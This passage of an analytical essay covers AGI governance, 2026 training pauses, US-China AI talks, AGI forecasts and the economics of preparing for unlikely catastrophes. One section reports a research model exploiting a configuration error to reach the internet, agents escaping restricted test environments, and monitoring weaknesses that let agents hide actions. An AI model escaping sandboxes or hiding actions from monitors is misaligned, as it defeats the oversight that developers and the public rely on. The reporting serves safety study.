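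Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI as a whole. A cartel of leading states and companies would agree on hardware, watermarks or safety protocols that set military systems apart from civilian ones. Companies might join so they could charge governments higher prices, avoid being shut out of valuable markets, or get public money to cover the cost of complying.

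A cartel is more realistic than a universal treaty because it requires less and gives companies a reason to cooperate. But it would not halt AGI, since a company could build AGI for civilian customers within the rules and its government could later take over the system. The cartel's founders would also set the standards for everyone else, so countries outside it might see it much as India sees the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

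### The steps of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was a small version of the accident in The Corked Bottle, and several companies slowed down afterwards. In August OpenAI said it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that.

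OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its restrictions on internet access.

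OpenAI did not disclose that it had restarted frontier AI training until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Inspectors would find it harder to confirm repairs in a rival's secret laboratory than these groups did at a cooperative company that had invited them in.

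The American government did not turn these pauses into rules. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Controls and audits may make a company more careful, but they do not limit how powerful its next model can be.

Separately, Washington and Beijing agreed during Xi Jinping's visit in late September to hold what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek publication InfoCom, noted that the White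 House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count.

The channel may need new domestic rules before it can work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

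Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline for the dialogue. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). News reports up to 20 November describe no separate session of the dialogue.

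Accounts of the summit's outcome differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on basic safety rules, but better-established outlets do not confirm this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions no breakthrough, only a Chinese statement promising greater cooperation on AI. The same day, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

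These steps are closer to the convention that followed Chernobyl than to The Corked Bottle. Companies stopped for days or weeks to repair their own security and decided for themselves when to resume. The two governments agreed to talk and warn each other, but neither accepted foreign inspectors or a limit on what it may build. A much worse accident might change that.

The chip dispute makes an agreed halt less likely. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, lists the restriction as a new source of friction. Verifying a halt would require China to reveal how many advanced chips it has and where they are, and American officials could use that information to tighten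 their controls.

### The case against a halt

Trump objects that rules would make the United States lose its lead. The worry is reasonable, even though he has an obvious interest in raising it. If inspections are patchy, a government that keeps the treaty may fall behind one that cheats, and may not find out until too late. The Corked Bottle is frightening partly because both great powers cheat, but it could be worse if only one did.

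A halt could also make AGI more dangerous by driving its development into secret military programmes. Hugging Face and OpenAI both told the public about the July attack, but a state that was breaking a treaty would have strong reason to conceal such an accident, and groups like METR would have no access to its models.

Delaying AGI could also lead to more deaths from disease. Nearly ten million people die of cancer each year. If AGI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean almost a million more deaths. Supporters of a halt can answer that narrower AI systems could continue to help medical researchers, and that a catastrophe with AGI could kill far more people. Whether delay would save lives overall depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree about that.

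Others object that a council able to switch off the world's AI chips could use that power to punish a government it disliked. Aarne and Petrie discuss safeguards, such as requiring several approvers to agree before the rules on the chips can change, and a fixed set of basic rules, like a bill of rights. These would make abuse harder, but a single approver could also block an urgent change when developers found a way round the old rules.

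A halt might also end suddenly. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. In the earlier example, a state that left the treaty with a million chips already running could complete the forbidden training run in 12 days. Lengthening that warning would require limiting each country to fewer chips or keeping many of them switched off, and governments would then lose much of the ordinary AI that their companies and hospitals use.

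## How likely are these pathways?

Most analysts call the pathways unlikely, but few have estimated how unlikely. Pavel and colleagues describe the outcomes they study as "perhaps unlikely but significant" and give no probability for any of their eight scenarios. They chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences, so the low probability is an assumption.

They also assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world, which sets aside one of the largest doubts. Yet they cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. If that survey is right, AGI itself is not a tail risk. The pathways could still be improbable, because AGI might arrive without overturning the international order. But forecasters have studied when AGI will arrive much more than what would happen next.

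### When AGI might arrive

Pavel and colleagues cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 published AI researchers, conducted in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*.

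| Forecasters | Date | What has to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | April–May 2026 | A product that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
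| Metaculus | July 2026 | A "general AI system", which must also handle some robotics | Median of October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's percentages in the table combine its answers on whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that they would agree. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The panel could take years to agree that an existing system was AGI.

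The researchers Grace surveyed gave dates 69 years apart for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of the answers must be badly wrong. Metaculus forecasts also vary with how strictly the question defines AGI. The median was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which doesn't have to control a robot, four years earlier than for the stricter question. Earlier in 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

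The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts. Its April 2025 scenario had AI automating coding in 2027. That December the group moved the milestone into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast is earlier still, though it assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but swings of several years within twelve months suggest that new evidence could move it again.

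Leaders of AI companies expect AGI soon. Gettel (2026), in *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, reports that Dario Amodei expects it in one to two years and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in two to four, while DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gives it a 50 percent chance by 2028. All three have a commercial reason to sound confident, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had expected only slightly faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress. When AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given it a 2.3 percent chance of doing so by then, and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research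 Institute (2025).

The company leaders' record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where four of the five settled predictions missed, including Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The tracker follows the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most exaggerated. Both records are consistent with leaders being roughly right about the direction of progress but expecting it too soon. However, people who predict test scores well may still be poor at predicting what governments will do.

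### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Several pathways become more likely if there is an intelligence explosion, so it matters whether one has begun. The best outside evidence came from METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews, training data and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the figure was 1.9 times.

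METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 percent of it. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace of progress to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Progress could stay at twice the old rate without accelerating into an explosion. METR saw no serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the coming 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

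Anthropic's staff report productivity gains far larger than those in the overall numbers. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But suppose they were right, and AI made part of the research process 12 times as fast without changing the rest. For the whole process to run 1.7 times as fast, that part must originally have taken about 45 percent of the time. Even if AI then did that part instantly, the whole process would run only 1.8 times as fast. Further acceleration would require AI to take over the remaining work, or experiments to finish sooner.

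METR says its estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that a computer can easily check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. METR also thinks it could be too low, because AI may soon take over more of the research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The lasting acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those.

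Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment about one company. The report shows that AI is helping substantially with AI research at Anthropic, but is much weaker evidence that the help will compound. Zvi, who found the results unsurprising, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

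### Forecasts of disaster

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world are harder to compare with the six pathways. In late 2025 researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even assuming cost-effective precautions, they put five above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

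The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An event can meet that definition without changing the international order. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005, and covid killed many millions of people, but the same countries dominated the world afterwards.

Other forecasts concern human extinction. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of paid debate hardly narrowed the gap. Some people in the industry give much higher figures. Mekelberg's *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade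 at 10 percent. According to Zvi, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within six to 12 months.

Anthropic's share prospectus also warns investors of a possible "existential threat to humanity", according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A prospectus is weak evidence, because companies list even unlikely dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hubinger's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, because he complained that his own employer had no plan for the problem.

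Extinction would end the international order, but the order could also collapse with nearly everyone still alive. None of these figures is the probability that one state will disarm the others or that a government will go to war over AGI.

### Combining probabilities

Without direct forecasts, an analyst can split a pathway into steps, estimate each step and multiply. For military dominance, the steps might be:

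1. Someone builds AGI in the next 20 years.
2. One country gains a lead of more than a few months.
3. It turns the lead into working weapons before its rivals adapt.
4. The weapons could disarm a nuclear-armed rival.
5. Its leaders are willing to use them, or can make others believe they are.

If a pathway has five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole pathway has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, and changing it changes the result greatly. A 70 percent chance at each step gives 17 percent, and a 30 percent chance gives 0.2 percent. An analyst can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into more steps, especially if they forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

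The analyst won't know the chances exactly, either. Suppose each of the five steps has either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance, and both are equally plausible. The overall probability still averages about 3 percent across the 32 combinations, but it is below 1 percent in 26 of them. A few combinations with much higher probabilities pull up the average. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, while arguing that the average misleads and that most plausible values are low.

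That works only if the uncertainties are independent. If one unknown fact, such as whether AI can rapidly improve itself, were equally likely to make all five chances 90 percent or all five 10 percent, the average chance of all five happening would be about 30 percent. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of models that treat disaster as the failure of several layers of protection. He argues that when people know nothing about the layers, the relationships between them make disaster more likely than it first appears.

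Small probabilities also add up across pathways. If each of the six had a 2 percent chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 percent.

The pathways are probably not independent, because most of them need AGI. The chance that at least one happens would be 2 percent if they could only happen together and 12 percent if no two could happen together. Some would also change the odds of others. A lasting halt to AGI development would prevent military dominance, and one country's sudden lead would make preventive war more likely.

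### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can also fail because its reasoning is mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the problem in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about estimates of very small risks. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an argument shows that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is 1 percent. Then

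P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the risk the argument gave, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. To bring the total down, someone has to check the argument more carefully. Making the one in a million smaller would achieve almost nothing.

Nuclear weapons scientists' predictions have proved both right and wrong. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises them for doing the calculations, which showed that it could not, and the 1945 test confirmed this. But in 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed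 that one form of lithium would hardly react.

Arguments about AGI deserve much less trust than calculations in nuclear physics. There are good reasons to think that submarines will stay hidden, but few people would put the chance of a flaw in those reasons as low as 1 percent. Forecasting models can also be wrong. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the pace of AI progress that had been reached by November, according to the group's reading of METR's report.

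Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, so it is a mistake to use *Probing the Improbable* only to raise probabilities. For example, if an argument puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 percent, but there is a 40 percent chance that the argument is flawed and the real figure is 1 percent, the overall chance is about 30 percent.

### Too few precedents

Another approach is to count how often the international order has changed. The settlements of 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1991 might all qualify, which makes four in just over two centuries. If such changes happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 20 years is about 32 percent. If only 1945 counts, it is about 9 percent. By the strict definition of an overturning, perhaps none counts, since even 1945 met it only in part. For that case, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds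 two imaginary periods to the record, one with an overturning and one without. Ten real periods of 20 years with no overturning then give a chance of 1/12, or about 8 percent, for the next 20 years.

These figures cover changes from any cause, so they don't measure the effect of AGI. The circumstances have also changed. Great wars preceded three of the four settlements, and only the last, the Soviet collapse, took place between states with large nuclear arsenals. It surprised most specialists. Analysts will rely on these rates if they think AGI resembles earlier inventions and ignore them if they think it will replace human judgment, and the historical record can't show which view is right.

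### Objections to the numbers

In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky objected in September 2026 that percentages for AI doom confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk means that the distribution of outcomes is known, as in a lottery, while uncertainty means that there are no past cases from which to build one. He accepts that people can state a number if everyone understands it as a personal degree of confidence, but warns that it looks like a measurement. He also distrusts a single figure because he thinks control over AI, like civilian control over an army, has to be maintained forever. If he is right, the risk recurs, and a figure means little without a time period. A 1 percent chance of losing control each year, for example, would add up to 26 percent over 30 years.

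In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgment. They say extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgment, and they don't think governments should act on numbers that nobody can explain. Their objection is strongest against forecasts of AI takeover. Preventive wars, coups and the spread of weapons have all happened before, so forecasters can use past cases to estimate the likelihood of some steps in the pathways.

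A range can express this kind of ignorance better than a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, and 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn recommends reporting both the lower end, which he calls belief, and the upper end, which he calls plausibility. For military dominance through AGI, belief might be close to zero because nobody has ever disarmed a nuclear power, while plausibility would be much higher because nobody has proved that it can't be done.

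Other critics think money shapes the forecasts more than evidence does. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation that lie too far in the future to check now, which keeps investors and governments interested. Claims that AI will upend world politics fit this description well, and they make AI companies look more important than they otherwise might. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and many recent claims are no longer vague or distant. The AI Futures Project, for example, has named a specific year, 2027.

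A more direct reason for doubt is that AI may spread as slowly as electricity did, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. If so, the pathways that depend on a sudden lead become much less likely, including military dominance, runaway growth and a war to prevent either. METR's findings don't refute this, since AI should spread fastest in the companies that build it. A similar acceleration in chip plants, weapons factories and government ministries would be stronger evidence against their view.

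## Why plan for events that will probably not happen?

A government can decide whether to prepare for an unlikely event without knowing its exact probability. It only has to judge whether the event is likely enough to make preparation worthwhile, which depends on how much harm the event would do, how much preparation would help, and how much preparation costs.

### What a small chance is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathway has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost the world $6 trillion, about 5 percent of a year's output. The expected loss is the probability times the cost:

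0.01 × $6 trillion = $60 billion.

A programme that cut the chance by a tenth would therefore be worth $6 billion. If it cost $600 million, it would break even at a probability of only 0.1 percent, so two officials whose estimates of the probability differed tenfold could still agree to fund it.

The danger may also last for years. A 1 percent chance each year adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, over a decade. A programme that held the yearly chance at 0.9 percent would cut the total to 8.6 percent and save about $55 billion in expected losses. But if the danger passed after two years, for example because a rival caught up, most of the later spending would be wasted.

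Each country has less reason to pay than the world as a whole does. A country that would bear 4 percent of the loss gains only $240 million from an improvement worth $6 billion to the world, so it may wait for someone else to act. Small countries have more reason to spend on limiting their own damage than on prevention. Costa Rica, for example, can't prevent an arms race, but it can protect its tax system from hackers.

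### Losses that nobody can undo

A country can rebuild after a recession or a cyberattack, but if a small group or a set of AI systems took power permanently, the loss would continue every year. At a 3 percent annual discount rate, a permanent loss of $6 trillion a year is equivalent to losing $200 trillion today, so a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $2 trillion.

The danger of a permanent loss also makes it valuable to keep options open. Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real and would then cause a loss of $600 billion, while a full defence costs $100 billion. Building the defence now costs more than the expected loss of $60 billion, so the government might do nothing. But suppose $5 billion of design work and training would let it build the defence quickly if evidence of the threat appeared. It would spend $5 billion for certain and another $100 billion one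 time in ten, an average of $15 billion. Even if the evidence came too late half the time, the average cost, including losses, would be $40 billion, still less than $60 billion.

Preparations can be hard to undo too. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, points out that a buildup of greenhouse gases may be very expensive to reverse, but that nobody can recover money spent on clean energy that turns out to be unnecessary. Similarly, a government that took over all AI development for fear of a rival might not want to give up that power when the fear passed. A government choosing between two equally effective preparations should prefer the one it can cancel.

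### The unfamiliar and the improbable

Governments may also underestimate how likely such events are. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, where he says that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. He thought this mistake sustains itself, because people don't study events that seem unlikely, so those events stay unfamiliar.

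Schelling thought the American government expected Japan to do something in 1941, but concentrated on the obvious moves and neglected to hedge against the one Japan chose, the attack on Pearl Harbor. He added that the attack was a long shot, but so was a Japanese war with the United States, and that once Japan had decided on war, the attack was hardly reckless.

Planners can ask how likely an event would become if something else happened first. A coup by secretly disloyal robots sounds absurd while armies have few robots. If there is a 10 percent chance that armies will come to rely on robots designed by AI systems, and a 10 percent chance of such a coup if they do, the overall chance is 1 percent. But a government that waited until it had the robots would face a 10 percent chance, with much less time to act.

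Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could see many of the trends behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

However, all of these are surprises that happened. A list of strange possibilities that officials dismissed and that never occurred would be much longer, but nobody keeps one. Wohlstetter also warned that clues look obvious afterwards because people forget the irrelevant and contradictory signals that surrounded them. Schelling's remark is therefore a good reason to study a strange event before calling it improbable, but it doesn't make the event more likely.

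### When the worst cases dominate

Most expected-loss calculations leave out the most extreme outcomes because they are so rare. That is safe only if probability falls faster than damage grows. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1 percent chance, so the expected loss is $10 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, the next one adds $1 billion, the one after that adds $0.1 billion, and the total levels off at about $11 billion. If each is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $10 billion and the total keeps growing.

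A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045 percent with the thin tail and 1.7 percent with the fat one, nearly 400 times as high. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

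Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines two assumptions:

- **People have to learn the spread of outcomes from limited experience.** Extreme events are rare, so past cases reveal little about how often they happen. A planner who allows for this ignorance ends up with a fat tail, even if the underlying process has a thin one.
- **Each dollar matters more to people as they get poorer, without any limit.** In one common formula, losing half of one's income counts as twice its dollar value, and losing nine-tenths counts as ten times its value. As income approaches zero, the multiple becomes infinite.

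Together they make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has for a slight reduction in the risk. Weitzman does not recommend that. He avoids the infinity by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the amount worth giving up then depends heavily on the value chosen. In one of his examples, removing a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe would justify giving up about 83 percent of consumption.

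In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus objects that both assumptions are very strong. If they held, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. He notes that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect what a government does. Pindyck shows that limiting how much an extra dollar can matter makes the expected loss finite, and that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. He still thinks insurance against catastrophe may be worthwhile, since it requires only a significant chance of a very bad outcome and an affordable way to reduce that chance.

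Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible disasters on the scale of climate catastrophe. AGI fits his first assumption well, since no one has any experience of it. His second assumption, that the possible loss is unlimited, fits only some of the pathways. If one country came to dominate the others economically, most people would still be alive, and many would be richer. Only extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI that left people in misery, comes close to an unlimited loss. For the other pathways, the useful part of Weitzman's argument is his objection to treating a small and uncertain probability as exactly zero.

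Nordhaus offers a practical test of whether rare events matter to a decision. Engineers writing a building code might plan for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, then repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1 percent and then 0.01 percent. If their advice stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. A defence ministry could do the same with attacks on its communications.

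### Pascal's mugging

Critics of planning for unlikely events can argue that expected-loss reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger without a weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Suppose the reward is a thousand quadrillion days of happy life, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger can deliver it. The expected gain is a thousand happy days, so by this reasoning Pascal should hand over the wallet. Anyone willing to invent a large enough number could rob him this way. Similarly, an official could justify any budget by describing a bad enough future.

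It is hard to reject this reasoning without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, but with a 0.1 percent lower chance of working. They then repeat the offer after each swap. Each swap looks sensible, but after 1,000 swaps the ticket has a 37 percent chance of working, and after 10,000 the chance is about one in 22,000.

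Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities against large stakes has one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, people should give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vastly better. On a timid theory, people may turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

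Philosophers have suggested several solutions. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) argues that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to keep the promise. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, a bigger promise is worth less. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. That is sensible advice for officials, since an astonishing result is often a sign of an error. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a philosophical blog post, argues that people can stop using formal decision theory when the values become huge.

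Planning for AGI mostly avoids the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominates a decision, because the probabilities are much larger. People insure their homes against fire even though the chance of one is well below 1 percent a year. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on large risks to voting, which most people consider reasonable although one vote hardly ever decides an election.

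But a decision to prepare should depend on the chance that the particular preparation will change the outcome, which may be far smaller than the chance of the pathway. If a pathway has a 1 percent chance of occurring and a conference has a one in a million chance of preventing it, the conference has a one in 100 million chance of changing the outcome. Its organisers could justify the cost only by claiming that the loss would be enormous, which is much like the mugger's argument. A government should ask them for evidence that the conference would help.

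### Likelier harms

Money and attention spent on AGI could instead go toward reducing harms that are certain. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and the world spends roughly $4 billion a year fighting it. The $6 billion from the earlier example would pay for more than a year of that work. Many poor countries would reasonably choose to fight malaria, especially if they doubt that Washington or Beijing would listen to their views on AGI.

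Other possible catastrophes also compete for money. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which seems to justify spending 10 percent of national income when considered alone, for a total of 120 percent. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that even when the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost, it may be best to avert only some. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, it is best to avert two and not the third, even though averting the third looks most worthwhile when each is considered alone.

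These results apply to projects that are large compared with the economy. For a few small projects, Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule that each is worth doing if its benefit exceeds its cost. Six billion dollars is about 0.005 percent of world output, so preparing for AGI need not crowd out a malaria programme. Senior officials' time is harder to expand. Schelling observed that the planners who matter also have to manage alliances, budgets and public debate. A president who spends a month on AGI may neglect a more likely crisis, such as a war over Taiwan that does not involve AGI. People who are not running the government day to day should therefore do much of the early work.

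### The one percent doctrine

In 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind argues that this attitude shaped later policy, including the decision to invade Iraq.

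The war that began in 2003 killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the American government hundreds of billions of dollars. It is not clear how much of this to blame on the doctrine, because Cheney and others told the public there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons, and the government had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein.

Iraq aside, Cheney's doctrine of treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is a mistake. A 1 percent chance of losing $6 trillion justifies spending up to $60 billion to remove the danger completely. Treating it as a certainty would justify spending a hundred times as much. The doctrine also can't be applied consistently, because the response has its own small risks. There was surely more than a 1 percent chance that invading Iraq would lead to a civil war. If Cheney had treated that as a certainty as well, he could not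 have used the doctrine to decide whether to invade.

A president might one day hear that there is a 1 percent chance that China is about to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate everyone else. Bombing Chinese data centres might carry a much higher chance of nuclear war. The 1 percent chance could justify spending on better intelligence or stronger defences, but not starting a war.

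### Planning for a race may help cause it

Expected-loss calculations usually assume that an event's probability is fixed, but planning for the event can change it. Suppose a plan would cut the $6 trillion loss by a tenth, to $5.4 trillion, but would also raise the chance of the event from 1 to 1.2 percent by making a rival nervous. The expected loss would rise from $60 billion to about $65 billion, before counting the cost of the plan. The plan does more harm than good if it raises the chance above about 1.11 percent, and nobody can measure a change that small.

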